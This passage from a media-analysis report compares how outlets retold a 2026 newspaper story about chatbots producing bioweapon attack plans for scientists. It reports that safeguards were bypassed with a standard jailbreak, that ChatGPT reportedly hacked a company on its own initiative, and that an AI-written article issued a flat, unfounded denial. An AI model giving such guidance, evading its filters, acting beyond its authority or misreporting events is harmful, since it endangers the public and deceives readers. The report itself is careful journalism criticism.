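| Reduced federal oversight and smaller biodefence requests | 12 | dropped |
| Sceptics on the years of practice a virus requires | 13 | dropped |
| Dario Amodei on why biology worries him most | 16 and 17 | kept |
| Alexandra Sanderford's defence of Claude | 27 | kept |
| Research on how little chatbots help with making a virus | 42 | dropped |

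Breitbart used Sanderford's comment, which comes well over halfway through the Times report, so its writer had already gone past the experts' estimate of the odds, the paragraph on the administration and the sceptics' first objection, all of which the article leaves out. Two of those three are next to passages that Breitbart used.

Breitbart deserves credit for including Sanderford's response, since Newser and Mugglehead gave no company's answer to the evidence. But she works for Anthropic and was defending its product, so a suspicious reader could easily discount her. Breitbart left out the doubts the Times had printed from people with no commercial stake in chatbots. Gustavo Palacios, for example, worried about what experienced people could do with AI but doubted that an amateur could build a virus. His doubt is more persuasive than Anthropic's because he shares the worry about AI.

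Breitbart supports the president, so it had a motive for leaving out the paragraph on the administration, but the omission is weak evidence that politics was the reason. Four of the seven summaries in the previous section, those by da Costa, Mugglehead, Newser and Wilkins, also leave it out, and none of these comes from a party-political outlet. Ynetnews included it, but had more room than any of the others.

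The omission looks more deliberate beside the article's ending, because Breitbart did find room for politics.

### The *Code Red* passage

Breitbart ended its article by promoting *Code Red: The Left, the Right, China, and the Race to Control AI*, a book by Wynton Hall, who works for Breitbart. The same passage appears in *NBC Weapons* (2026), a close paraphrase of the Breitbart article published by StrategyPage, an American site about military affairs. "NBC" in the StrategyPage title stands for nuclear, biological and chemical.

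StrategyPage's version describes the book as "the definitive guide" to how the MAGA movement, Trump's political following, can form positions on AI without giving control of the country to "the leftists of Silicon Valley" or letting the Chinese take over the world.

Dance did not discuss the politics of the companies' staff or mention China in the Times report. The *Code Red* passage changes the subject from a chatbot that planned a massacre for a Stanford scientist to whether the left, the right or China will control the technology.

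In Entman's terms, the passage supplies a new cause, the politics of the people who build AI, and a new remedy, which is for one political movement to work out its own policy. The remedy fits the evidence badly because the unreleased chatbot's answers came from a failure of safeguards, and nothing Relman or Esvelt described would have been different if the engineers had held other political views.

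The book's argument is closer to the Times report than its advertisement is. The passage then quotes Hall on the "democratization" of deadly weapons, by which he means that knowledge once confined to superpowers will gradually reach many individuals, in and out of government. Hall's claim fairly states the broad version of the risk, and dozens of experts had told the Times something similar.

But the Times report also contained the case against the broad version, and Breitbart left out most of it, including Palacios, the sceptics and the research on novices. The only doubt left to weigh against Hall's conclusion is Sanderford's, and she was commenting on a single toxin recipe.

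Hall also wrote that it is especially important to keep the ability to plan such an attack away from terrorists. Esvelt's proposal to reserve some biological information for approved users is one way to attempt this. An obvious next question is whether the federal government is doing its part, which the omitted paragraph covered. That paragraph also included the White House's defence, so Breitbart could have reported the criticism and quoted the administration's reply.

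Breitbart may simply have added the passage to sell a colleague's book rather than to interpret the news, since it refers to nothing in the Times report and could follow almost any article on AI. Its position still matters because the article ends with its description of what sort of problem readers have been reading about.

### "More than a dozen experts"

Breitbart's error in the number concerns a single noun.

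| Outlet | Date | Wording | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | 29 April | "more than a dozen chatbot conversations" | conversations |
| Breitbart | 29 April | transcripts from "more than a dozen experts" | people |
| StrategyPage | 17 May | "Transcripts shared by more than a dozen experts" | people |

The Times wrote that "some" members of a small group had supplied chats, but did not say how many. It identified only Esvelt and the anonymous scientist in the Midwest as sources of particular conversations, and most of the examples were Esvelt's.

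The sentence in the Times begins with experts and ends with conversations, so a writer shortening it could easily attach the number to the wrong one. Nearby, the article also mentions dozens of experts who spoke to the Times about the general risk and seven more who reviewed the transcripts.

The slip is small, but it makes the evidence look much stronger. A dozen or so hand-picked conversations are a small sample, while more than a dozen experts who each handed over transcripts would be independent sources. If that many specialists had separately used public chatbots and all received plans for an attack, readers could reasonably conclude that such answers are common. The Times report can't support that conclusion, and Dance didn't draw it.

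Mugglehead, though careless about much else, correctly applied the number to transcripts, and so did the trade-press article *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests*. The other outlets could have avoided the mistake by rereading the sentence.

That makes the error useful for working out who copied whom. Scholars who edit old manuscripts reason the same way. If two copies share a mistake that the original lacks, they probably have a common ancestor that contained it. An editor learns little about how two copies are related when both match the original, since each scribe could have worked from it directly.

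StrategyPage's text almost certainly came from Breitbart, either directly or through a third site that had already copied it. Both articles end with the same passage promoting *Code Red*, a Breitbart employee's book, and that passage is not in the Times report. The shared mistake alone would not prove copying, because it is easy to make and two hurried writers could have misread the same sentence independently.

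Readers of StrategyPage can't discover this from the article, which attributes the story to "an American newspaper reporter" and names neither the Times nor Breitbart. It also removes the names of Relman, Esvelt, Sanderford, Amodei and Hall, but keeps those of their universities and companies.

### StrategyPage's synonyms

StrategyPage mostly kept the order of Breitbart's sentences and replaced individual words. Some replacements changed the meaning, but many were merely odd. For example, the pathogen that the Times report called "infamous" became "disreputable", and Relman went for a walk "to clarify the situation" instead of to clear his head.

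The worst substitution is in Hall's warning. Breitbart's text was about keeping terrorists from gaining the ability to plan a mass-casualty attack. StrategyPage's version has "activists both foreign and domestic" instead of terrorists. Because the sentence comes just after the one about Silicon Valley leftists, a reader could easily take it to mean that political campaigners are the likely mass murderers. Hall didn't write that, and StrategyPage probably didn't intend it, given how clumsy its other substitutions are.

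The Times and Breitbart described Relman as having "advised" the federal government on biological threats, but StrategyPage wrote that he had "directed" it. The change makes his alarm sound like an official assessment, because a director would have been in charge of policy, while officials may ignore an adviser's opinion.

Amodei had written that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". StrategyPage attributed this worry to unnamed "investigators", who it said were "most troubled" about biology. This presented one executive's opinion as the settled view of a profession, and hid the fact that it came from the head of a company that makes one of the chatbots in the story.

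StrategyPage also removed quotation marks. Relman's best-known sentence, about answers to questions he had not thought to ask, appears as an unattributed first-person fragment, so it reads as if the StrategyPage writer had used the chatbot. StrategyPage also changed his phrase "deviousness and cunning" to "deceitfulness and expertise". "Cunning" describes the plan, but "expertise" suggests that the chatbot's science was sound, which Relman is not quoted as saying. Wilkins had implied something similar in Futurism with the word "viable".

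The missing quotation marks had the opposite effect on Sanderford's defence. Her remark about the gap between plausible-sounding text and real help appears alone in StrategyPage as a statement of fact. Readers of the article's earlier paragraphs will have taken the danger as established, but here StrategyPage seems to assert in its own voice that the danger is slight. The Times had presented a dispute between Sanderford and Esvelt, and StrategyPage left out Esvelt's side.

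StrategyPage also makes two smaller changes to the account of Relman's test. Relman thought the company's new guardrails were "insufficient", but StrategyPage says he called them "ineffective", which means that they did not work rather than that they did not do enough. It also calls his session a "safety test" and, one sentence later, a "security test". A safety test examines the chatbot, while a security test could equally be an exercise to find weak points in the place that the chatbot proposed to attack, in which case proposing an attack was the chatbot's assigned task.

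The pattern suggests that a person or a program replaced words in the text without checking what each sentence meant. One sentence about *Code Red* begins with "An author who wrote" and has no main verb, the kind of error that results when a name is removed and the rest of the sentence is left unchanged. An appeal for donations on the same page may explain the haste. In it, the site tells readers that Facebook, Twitter and now AI have damaged its business and that its writers go unpaid in some months.

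StrategyPage scores 1 on the ten-point checklist. It earns half a mark for mentioning an unnamed chatbot that later got more safeguards, and half for including Anthropic's reply. It gets nothing for the number of conversations, because it counted the wrong thing.

### The Post Millennial

Not every conservative outlet gave the story a political frame. The Post Millennial's short retelling, *Scientist reveals AI chatbot gave him instructions for how to create, deploy*, mentions no party, government policy or foreign rival. It has the same faults as articles on the more sensational technology sites.

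The headline ends with the words "genocidal bioweapon". Genocide means an attempt to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The plan Relman described was meant to kill as many people as possible, and nothing in the Times report suggests that it singled out a group. Dance had used "massacre", which is strong but accurate.

The article's second sentence says people have accused chatbots of being "complicit in instances of murder". The writer names no case and does not return to the subject. The sentence presents Relman's chatbot as the latest of several implicated in crimes, though it adds no evidence about biological weapons.

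The Post Millennial is more reassuring than the Times on one point. It reports that the company added guardrails after the test to stop the chatbot from giving such knowledge to the public, but omits Relman's view that they were not enough, so a reader could conclude that the company had fixed the problem. The article also leaves out every company's reply and every expert's doubt, so it scores half a mark, for the guardrails and the unnamed product.

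The Post Millennial may have taken some of the wording of its opening from Breitbart, as StrategyPage did. The Post Millennial and StrategyPage both say that a Stanford scientist was "shaken", that the chatbot "outlined a detailed plan" and that this happened during a "safety test". The Times used "shaken" but neither of the other phrases. The evidence is much weaker for The Post Millennial than for StrategyPage, because these phrases are common and The Post Millennial's article credits the Times and contains neither the miscounted experts nor the book.

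Gateway Pundit, another site on the American right, also picked up the story. Its article has no checklist score.

### A counterpart on the left

If Breitbart left out the administration's record because it was embarrassing, a left-leaning partisan outlet would have had good reason to lead with it. The closest example retells a different newspaper's report. In August 2026, The Daily Beast's *Trump launches embarrassing bioweapon reversal after firing researchers* (2026) retold a Washington Post story about how many White House staff work on biological threats.

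According to that account, up to 30 experts had worked on protecting the country from weaponised pathogens under President Biden. Under Trump the number fell so far that at times nobody worked solely on the subject. The administration was now trying to make up for the cuts as fears grew about what AI could do.

This article is based on a different original, so the checklist can't be used to score it, but Entman's four functions apply reasonably well. The article presents the problem as a government unprepared for new weapons, and the cause as the president, who "scythed away" at the staff. The word "embarrassing" in the headline supplies the moral judgement, and the subheading hints at the remedy by saying that the researchers perhaps should not have been fired. AI appears almost entirely as a source of weapons "straight out of a horror movie".

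The Daily Beast and Breitbart therefore look like opposites, since the Daily Beast made the administration's cuts the whole story and Breitbart wrote about the same danger without them. The Daily Beast's framing is at least connected to its facts, because the Washington Post story was about staffing, whereas nothing in the Times report led to Breitbart's mention of *Code Red*. The verbs also differ in a way that suits each side. The Daily Beast wrote that the experts had been "fired", while the Times, describing a similar loss of staff, wrote more neutrally that several had "left".

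The comparison is a weak test of whether politics changed the framing, because the left-wing and right-wing outlets were not working from the same article in the same week. The Daily Beast wrote more than three months later, and its source was a Washington Post story mainly about the cuts. A right-wing outlet retelling that story might well have mentioned the cuts too, since the story had little else to report.

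### What the Ground News count can show

Ground News labels outlets as left, centre or right and shows how coverage of each event divides among the three groups. An early count for the Times story listed 14 sources, with four on the left, three in the centre, five on the right and two unrated.

Outlets on both the left and the right covered the story. The nine rated sources that lean one way or the other split five to four.

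The figures changed as more articles appeared. A later copy of Ground News' *AI Chatbots Gave Scientists Bioweapon Guidance* (2026) lists 17 articles and puts 46 per cent of the sources on the right, up from 42 per cent (five out of 12). The new figure is consistent with six out of 13, so a single additional outlet could explain the apparent shift to the right.

A count of this kind does not measure framing, because Ground News labels each outlet regardless of what the particular article says. Breitbart and a right-leaning newspaper that printed the syndicated Times text in full would each count as one source on the right, even though the newspaper's version would include all ten checklist points and Breitbart's would omit the experts' estimate of the odds and add an advertisement.

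Reading and scoring all nine articles would help, but nine is very few. If five omitted the administration's record, and those were exactly the five from right-leaning outlets, it would be reasonable to suspect politics, because random omissions would divide that cleanly only once in 126 times. But if one right-leaning outlet mentioned the record and one left-leaning outlet left it out, chance alone would produce a division at least that uneven one time in six. Real coverage rarely divides cleanly, and with only nine articles, almost any exception would make the result inconclusive.

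That calculation also assumes that each outlet decided for itself what to include, but the miscounted experts show that this is false. An aggregator would list Breitbart and StrategyPage as two sources, although StrategyPage's writer did little more than reword what Breitbart had selected.

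## The Spanish-, Arabic-, Greek- and Russian-language press

Searches in Spanish, Arabic, Greek and Russian for retellings of the Times report found none dated between 29 April and 31 May 2026, so none could be scored on the ten-point checklist. Such retellings may well exist. There were few searches, only one of them in Greek, and the index they used consists mostly of English pages.

They did find articles about two later stories, which are easy to confuse with the April one because all three involve AI, biological weapons and a large American newspaper. The first was a Wall Street Journal report of late July 2026 about people who had asked ChatGPT how to make weapons and poisons. The second was a Times analysis of September 2026 about the danger of a new biological arms race. The July report is more useful for comparison because several outlets owned or funded by the Russian state retold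 it within a day.

The Greek page, Madata.GR's *New York Times* (2026), covers the September analysis. Its headline continues with fears of "a new biological weapons race". The page is dated 15 September and cites another Greek site, Enikos, as its source. One sentence says that biosecurity experts had warned in April that it was worryingly easy to get chatbots to explain ways of making pathogens more dangerous. This is a fair but incomplete summary, as it omits the advice on using a weapon and doesn't mention that the warning had appeared in the Times.

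The rest of Madata.GR's page was calmer about chatbots than most of the English retellings. It said that AI has not yet turned a lone user into a maker of deadly pathogens, and that the main danger comes from newer models trained directly on DNA, cells and genomes. Nearly every English summary left out the comparable research on novices. Madata.GR was less careful about Anthropic, which had blocked several people who were "possibly" trying to use pathogens as weapons. The article said these cases confirmed the fears of malicious use. Possible attempts cannot confirm that, and Dustin Volz had reported in the Times that Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists it blocked had a legitimate purpose.

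### "Wiping out humanity" and "protection doesn't work"

The searches also did not trace two headline ideas to any outlet, one about wiping out humanity and the other that "protection doesn't work". They covered the first only in Arabic and the second only in Russian, so either could have come from another language or another story. Both are still worth checking against the Times report, because a hurried headline writer could plausibly have drawn them from it.

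Dance wrote that an effective biological weapon could potentially kill millions of people. The world has a little over eight billion people, so even ten million deaths would be about one person in 800. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but humanity would survive. "Wiping out humanity" exaggerates the harm several hundred times. It also omits the word "potentially" and the view of most experts that a major catastrophe is unlikely.

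The chats don't support the phrase either. Relman's chatbot planned a single attack, and most of the other examples concerned one city, livestock, a crop or rodents. The long answer from Google's Deep Research was about a virus that had once caused a pandemic, which humanity survived. Some researchers argue that an engineered pandemic could threaten human survival, but nobody in the text The Star reprinted does.

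The phrase "wiping out humanity" could have come from a careless translation. The nearest English headline, in The Post Millennial, has "genocidal bioweapon". The Arabic term for genocide combines the noun *ibada* (extermination) with an adjective, while *ibada* followed by the word for humanity gives "wiping out humanity", so a translator could confuse the two without noticing. Or the phrase may belong to the July story. RT's *De ChatGPT a bioataques* (2026), a retelling of the Wall Street Journal report by the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, mentions a growing number of questions to chatbots about "how to kill en masse". Both explanations are guesses, and only the headline itself could confirm either one.

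"Protection doesn't work" is much closer to what the Times reported. Relman thought his chatbot's new guardrails were insufficient, Cassidy Nelson compared the models' safeguards to a flimsy fence, and the Times got past ChatGPT's filters with a standard jailbreak. But the report also describes safeguards that worked at least some of the time. ChatGPT repeatedly warned Esvelt and refused one request before answering a similar one, and the current version of Claude refused the Times's questions about a threat to crops. Dance also cited a comparison in which Google's latest model was worse than its rivals at refusing high-risk biological questions, which means that some companies' safeguards had at least some effect.

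The evidence would have supported a headline saying that the protection is easy to get around. A security specialist might see little difference between that and "doesn't work", since safeguards have to stop determined people and these didn't. Most other readers would take "doesn't work" to mean that anyone who asks gets an answer. StrategyPage made a similar change when it replaced Relman's "insufficient" with "ineffective".

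If the headline was Russian, the translation may be partly to blame. The obvious wording would be *zashchita ne rabotaet*. Because Russian has no articles, this can mean either that a particular safeguard is failing or that safeguards in general don't work, and an English translator has to choose between them.

### Real users and hired testers

The chats the Times obtained came from experts who were trying to get dangerous answers. The only suspected attacker in its report was the doctor arrested in Gujarat, and Dance cited only an investigator's remark as evidence that he had used chatbots. The Wall Street Journal wrote mainly about ordinary account holders. According to RT, OpenAI detected hundreds of queries about producing biological weapons and toxins after it made its models more powerful. Specialists in biology and terrorism later examined the answers and judged them "deadly accurate",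 in the words of Lenta.ru's retelling, *Нейросеть научила пользователей изготавливать оружие массового поражения* ("Neural network taught users to make weapons of mass destruction", 2026).

Tests by experts can't show whether ordinary users ask such questions, and the Gujarat case was a single example. The July report provided much of the missing evidence, with hundreds of queries that no company had commissioned. It also partly addressed the objection that experts had picked the April chats.

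A user's messages don't reveal who the user is. Some of the people OpenAI blocked may have been curious, writing a thriller, or testing what the chatbot would allow. RT mentions one who hinted at wanting to kill their parents. That is more direct evidence of bad intent than anything in the April chats, though it suggests a murder rather than a mass attack. As retold by RT and Lenta.ru, the July report does not describe anyone who made or used a weapon. It therefore adds little evidence about uplift to the Times report, in which specialists were impressed by the text but there was no evidence of what a reader could do with it.

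A Russian-language Ukrainian site drew the distinction most clearly. Its article, *ChatGPT и создание биологического оружия* ("ChatGPT and the creation of biological weapons"), reports that the queries were real attempts to obtain harmful information, not internal tests of the system. But its opening sentence says users "conducted testing" of the chatbot, so anyone who read only that sentence would picture something like Relman's work in April.

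The Ukrainian article adds that most of the queries concerned poisons and that the answers were too detailed only "in a number of cases". The subheading of *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט*, in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, similarly says that the models gave frighteningly accurate answers "in some cases". The main headline is less measured and says that ChatGPT fell into "the simplest trap".

RT reported "hundreds" of queries but not how many drew dangerous answers, and Lenta.ru gave neither figure. Their readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT gave usable steps to a handful of people out of several hundred, which would mean its filters mostly worked, or to half of them, which would mean the filters barely worked.

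Lenta.ru dates the questions to February 2026, while RT reports OpenAI's statement that it has monitored every query to its advanced systems since April 2025. If both are right, and the model in question counted as advanced, the monitoring was already running when ChatGPT gave these answers. It would have helped OpenAI find the users afterwards, which fits with the company's decision to block the accounts, but it would not have stopped the chatbot from replying. OpenAI's statement that it "monitors 100 per cent" of these queries would therefore be less reassuring than it sounds.

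### The July headlines

Russian and Russian-backed outlets retold the report quickly. Lenta.ru, which belongs to the internet company Rambler Group, was the first of those found to publish. Less than four hours later, Vesti, the news site of the state broadcasting company VGTRK, published Taisiya Zakharova's (Захарова, 2026) *ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать биологическое оружие, пишет WSJ*. The business news site BFM.ru ran *ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать яды и биологическое оружие* (2026) that morning. Life.ru, which carries a notice of financial support from Russia's digital development ministry, followed in the afternoon with *ChatGPT выдавал инструкции по созданию биологического оружия и опасного вируса* (2026). The Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, was the last to publish, with *美媒：美国担忧ChatGPT提供生物武器制造指导* (2026).

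| Retelling | Language | Moscow time, 27 July | Headline, translated literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenta.ru | Russian | 04:14 | Neural network taught users to make weapons of mass destruction |
| Zakharova | Russian | 07:57 | ChatGPT was teaching users to create biological weapons, writes WSJ |
| RT | Spanish | 09:21 | From ChatGPT to bioattacks: how AI becomes a manual of biological weapons |
| BFM.ru | Russian | 10:56 | ChatGPT was teaching users to create poisons and biological weapons |
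| Life.ru | Russian | 16:01 | ChatGPT was giving out instructions for creating biological weapons and a dangerous virus |
| Sputnik | Chinese | 21:21 | US media: US worries ChatGPT provides guidance on making biological weapons |

"Weapons of mass destruction" normally means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so Lenta.ru's term is not false, but it is vaguer and more frightening than "biological weapons" and may make readers think of nuclear bombs first. It also fits the July report badly. Most of the questions were about poisons, which can kill one person as easily as many, and Lenta.ru's list also included napalm, an incendiary that the usual definition leaves out. A subheading uses "biological weapons" and names the Wall Street Journal, though it misspells ChatGPT as "GhatGPT". The article carries the byline of the site's night editor.

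BFM.ru put poisons before biological weapons, which better matches the balance of the queries. In its summary line, it asked how users got around the chatbot's protective algorithms, whereas some of the English retellings in April described chatbots escaping their makers' control.

The English translations only partly convey the differences between the Russian verbs. Russian verbs come in pairs, one for a completed action and one for an action without regard to its result. Lenta.ru used *nauchila*, the completed form of "taught", which implies that the users learned to make the weapons. Zakharova and BFM.ru used *uchil*, which describes the teaching but leaves open whether anybody learned. No account of the July report mentions a user who had learned to make a weapon, so *uchil* is safer. Life.ru used *vydaval*, "was giving out", which suits the evidence best because it describes only what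 the chatbot produced. However, its headline also lists "a dangerous virus" as something users could create, while BFM.ru and RT describe questions about altering an existing virus.

Life.ru illustrated its article with a picture that its editors had made using ChatGPT, and credited it as such.

RT's alarming headline mentions ChatGPT and then "bioattacks", a plural that could lead readers to expect attacks in the article, which contains none. The subheading gives the industry's explanation of why the problem is hard to solve, reporting that AI laboratories find it hard to block this material completely and that blocking it can interfere with legitimate uses. Ynetnews had also put the companies' side in its subheading in April.

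### The schoolchild and the police

Zakharova and Lenta.ru probably relied on the same Russian text. Both call a weapon made with a virus "bacteriological," though they use "biological" elsewhere. Russians sometimes use the older word loosely for any biological weapon, but two people translating separately from English would be unlikely to switch to it at the same point. Zakharova and Lenta.ru also quote the same sentence fragment word for word, about a schoolchild who could have used the instructions.

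Zakharova can't have copied everything from Lenta.ru, because she reports that OpenAI blocked the accounts and Lenta.ru does not. Either she added that from the Wall Street Journal or a fuller version of the story, or both writers shortened a third text, perhaps one from a news agency. Either way, the two texts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as with Breitbart and StrategyPage.

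The outlets differ in how they describe the simplicity of the chatbot's instructions. In Lenta.ru and Zakharova's article, "any schoolchild interested in biology" could use ChatGPT's guide. RT describes instructions simple enough for a secondary school student to follow. The Ukrainian article reports only that the chatbot presented its information accessibly, at a basic level. The Ukrainian wording describes the writing, while the wording in Lenta.ru and Zakharova's article comes close to describing what a teenager could accomplish. RT's wording falls in between, because "follow" can mean either understanding instructions or carrying them out.

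A clearly written chatbot answer doesn't refute Gustavo Palacios's doubt that an amateur could build a virus, because the difficulty he described is in doing the work. The gap between reading instructions and carrying them out is presumably smaller for a simple poison, which is another reason to treat poisons and viruses separately.

The Russian phrase for "deadly accurate", *smertelno tochnye*, has a similar problem. It looks like a word-for-word translation of an English idiom that can simply mean "very accurate", but the reference to death is more literal in Russian. The Ukrainian article has "extremely accurate", which loses the pun but is harder to misread.

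The table compares the three full articles on some facts that affect how a reader would judge OpenAI and the danger.

| Fact about the July report | Lenta.ru | Zakharova | RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave dangerous answers in some cases | without "some" | without "some" | yes |
| OpenAI blocked the accounts | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI did not tell the authorities | no | changed | yes |
| OpenAI described its safeguards | no | no | yes |
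| Users put similar questions to other companies' chatbots | no | no | yes |
| Strict blocking can affect legitimate users | no | no | yes |

RT and Sputnik both reported that OpenAI blocked the users without informing the authorities, and Maariv wrote in its subheading that the authorities had no idea what was going on. Zakharova instead wrote that what had happened "did not alarm" law enforcement. Her version suggests that the police knew and did not care, which shifts the blame for inaction from OpenAI to them.

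A mistranslation would easily explain this. The English verb "alert" means to warn somebody, while its closest Russian counterpart, *nastorozhit*, means to make somebody wary. A sentence about a company that did not alert the police could therefore become one about police who did not become wary. RT kept the right meaning with *no alertó a las autoridades*.

RT made a subtler mistake in the same passage when it wrote that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities "since" no US federal law obliges AI companies to restrict or report such queries. The lack of a duty to report means OpenAI was free to stay silent, but does not explain why it did. *ChatGPT и создание биологического оружия* reports OpenAI's statement that it can pass offenders' data to the police when there is real danger. The company may therefore have reviewed these cases and decided that they did not meet that threshold. RT's explanation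 leaves out this possibility and the question of how OpenAI would have made that decision.

Lenta.ru left out the blocked accounts, though it had room for them. Its article and Zakharova's are each a little under 110 words in Russian. Zakharova used about 23 words on the accounts and the police, while Lenta.ru used about 30 on an unrelated claim that an Anthropic model called Mythos had broken into nearly all the classified resources of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service.

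RT's article is more than three times as long. The extra length has benefits, but the article also repeats technical examples from the chats that Lenta.ru and Zakharova left out. Readers don't need these examples to judge OpenAI's conduct, and Esvelt and other scientists had feared that news articles would spread this sort of detail.

### Politics in the state-linked versions

The July retellings contain little open politics, although a Russian state outlet has an obvious interest in a story about dangerous American technology. Zakharova's article, which appeared in the outlet with the clearest state ownership, condenses the report into a few sentences and draws no conclusion from it. Its only criticism of American institutions is the claim that police officers felt no alarm, and a translation error explains that claim better than a political motive does. A writer who wanted to embarrass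 an American company would have done better to report that OpenAI had kept the matter from the police.

RT includes more political material, describing a regulatory vacuum in the United States and reporting that senior White House and Pentagon officials have debated the risk since Joe Biden's presidency. In Entman's terms, this adds a cause, because it frames the chatbot's answers as partly a failure of American law.

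But RT probably took that cause from the Wall Street Journal. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-written entry in the intergovernmental economic organisation's incident database, also mentions regulatory gaps "particularly in the United States". Since the OECD's summary of the same news includes this point too, it makes no sense to see it as Russian propaganda. RT also weakened its own account of the vacuum by reporting that the US government had acted. The Commerce Department had restricted foreign use of two Anthropic models, which led the company to suspend all access until it had fixed weaknesses in the safeguards.

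RT gives the companies a reasonable hearing, although its sentence structure slightly disadvantages OpenAI. It puts the company's defence in a clause that begins "although" and gives the main clause to Amy Chang, who directs research on AI threats at the American technology company Cisco and warns that a few exchanges can still get past the barriers. The last paragraph explains that some of the companies offer less restricted models to verified organisations. Esvelt had proposed something close to this in April. Several English retellings of the Times report were less fair than RT's, and Breitbart's promotion of *Code Red* was far more political.

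Sputnik changed the subject more. Its headline is about American worry over ChatGPT's answers, and its first sentence says the White House and the Pentagon fear that the chatbot *may* give users detailed guidance. For a Chinese reader, this turns the story into one about a rival government's anxiety, but it also makes the claim about ChatGPT weaker than in any of the Russian headlines. The body then reports that chatbots had given fairly detailed explanations. The article ends with ChatGPT's first million users and Elon Musk's departure from OpenAI, stock background unrelated to weapons or Russian policy.

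The Times report would have offered these outlets better material, since a Russian editor who wanted to criticise Washington would only have had to translate its paragraph on the Trump administration. An April article from RT or Vesti would therefore be a better test of political selection than anything they published in July.

Politics may have a subtler influence through the material around an article. Lenta.ru and Zakharova both end with a paragraph that begins "Earlier" and links to a previous story, as Russian news sites often do. In Lenta.ru's item, one American company's AI defeats America's own intelligence service, and in Zakharova's, ChatGPT hacks the AI company Hugging Face on its own initiative. Neither item is about biology. Like the *Code Red* passage in Breitbart, they change what the reader thinks about last, but they offer no remedy and no instructions for any political movement.

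Below Zakharova's text, the site lists eight more articles, four of them about filed or planned lawsuits against OpenAI. Software may well have picked them by topic, since the page is tagged ChatGPT and OpenAI. Even so, a regular reader would see OpenAI mostly as a company in trouble, and the July report as one more case. The list also includes a story about Russia's digital development ministry using ChatGPT to draft a set of points warning the public about the dangers of AI.

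## Accounts of the story written by AI systems

Software wrote some of the accounts of the Times report. One came from Gemini, whose answers to Esvelt were part of Dance's evidence.

### Gemini on Gemini

The news aggregator PulseAugur credits its short summary of the story to gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small, cheap Google model, and says the summary was generated "from 2 sources". One source is a post on the social network Mastodon that links to the Times article and quotes its opening, so it adds no independent information.

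The summary correctly reports that an AI company had hired Relman to test its product, but it gets one of his motives wrong. According to the summary, he asked for details to be kept from the public because the chatbot's answer disturbed him so much. In the Times report, he asked because he feared inspiring an attack. Wilkins had also mixed up Relman's motives in Futurism. Both people and programs tend to make this kind of error when they shorten a text.

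PulseAugur's summary is about Relman's chatbot and isn't a reply to what the Times reported about Gemini. Searches found no Substack post quoting such a reply, though one may exist. Any reader can produce a reply by pasting the article into Gemini and asking for one, but the result would be poor evidence about what happened.

A language model composes an answer by predicting likely text piece by piece, and it draws on its training, the user's prompt and any web pages it retrieves. Training that ended before 29 April 2026 could not have included the Times report. A prompt might contain the article, and a web search might add Google's statements or someone's retelling. Unless someone supplies them, Gemini has no access to Esvelt's full transcripts, Google's internal test results or the company's records of what other people asked. Esvelt also used an earlier model, so a reader who asks Gemini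 today may get an answer from a different one.

If Gemini replied that its safeguards had improved, the claim would probably come from what Google had already told the press, so a journalist who quoted both would be counting one source twice. An apology would be no better as evidence, since the model could produce one without any record of the chats in question.

An AI system's account of the story also depends on how the question is worded. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a toolkit alongside a study of AI assistants. It lists "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording, including sycophancy" among the assistants' faults. Sycophancy here means giving users the answer they seem to want. On the same day, the same model might apologize to someone who asks why Gemini helped terrorists and dispute the Times report when someone else asks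 whether it was exaggerated.

A blogger ran into a similar problem in June 2026, when he asked Gemini which person was the biggest threat to world peace and the global economy. In *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* (That Privacy Guy, 2026), he says he got an answer only after he had "dragged it out of the thing". He quotes what Gemini wrote about its own guardrails, but concedes that the quotation alone proves nothing.

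Google's spokesperson is a different kind of source. The spokesperson told the Times that the newest models would refuse the more serious questions and that company biologists had judged Esvelt's chats harmless. The spokesperson had an obvious interest in saying so, but people at Google had examined the chats, the company is answerable for the statement, and reporters can ask how the biologists reached their view.

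AI systems can also test part of the story. If the newest Gemini refuses the Midwestern scientist's request for a virus protocol, the refusal supports Google's claim. Gemini's prediction that it would refuse does not support the claim, because a model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong. The Times tested actual behaviour when it asked Claude questions about a crop disease and reported the responses.

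*The Dark Side of AI Assistance* (The AI School Librarian, 2026), from a Substack newsletter for school librarians, left out the testable part of Google's reply. It reported on 5 May that, according to Google, newer models "have stronger protections". That is much vaguer than a promise that the models will refuse particular questions, and nearly any change to a filter would make it true. The newsletter was otherwise fairer than most short retellings, because it included replies from all three companies and noted that some of the chatbots' information was inaccurate or incomplete. It also argued that flawed instructions can still give people "dangerous confidence", which is true, although an attacker who confidently follows a wrong protocol is also more likely to fail.

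### The denial on AI Directory

AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, published a short article on whether scientists had given chatbot transcripts about biological weapons to the Times. The article, which listed "NYTimes" as its source at the bottom, concluded that no credible, publicly confirmed reporting supported the claim.

The article has no date, but a web index copied it on 29 April 2026, the day the Times published its report. The article is unlikely to be much older than that, because it discusses the transcripts the Times described in its report.

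The account carries no author's name and no notice of automation, but its wording strongly suggests that a language model wrote it. The denial begins "Based on the available context provided here", and a later sentence mentions a study "described in the provided context". Programmers use "context" for the background text they give a model along with its instructions. A person writing from their own reading would have no reason to use either phrase.

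The rest is a reconstruction. The claim that AI Directory examined closely resembles a photo caption in The Star's reprint of the Times report. The caption mentions scientists who shared transcripts and chatbots that described using weapons in public spaces. A program may have taken a headline and a similar one-line summary from a news feed. It probably couldn't read the article, because the Times keeps most of its work behind a paywall (the Mastodon post used a "gift" link, which lets non-subscribers read an article). The program would then have searched for other coverage and found only older material, because search indexes take time to add new pages. A model instructed to use only the supplied text would have found nothing in it about transcripts.

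AI Directory wrote that there were no reports, although the model could truthfully have written that the search had found none. The body of the article hints at the search's limits by referring to the "available context", but the subheading and one-sentence summary do not, so readers who stop at the summary see only a flat denial.

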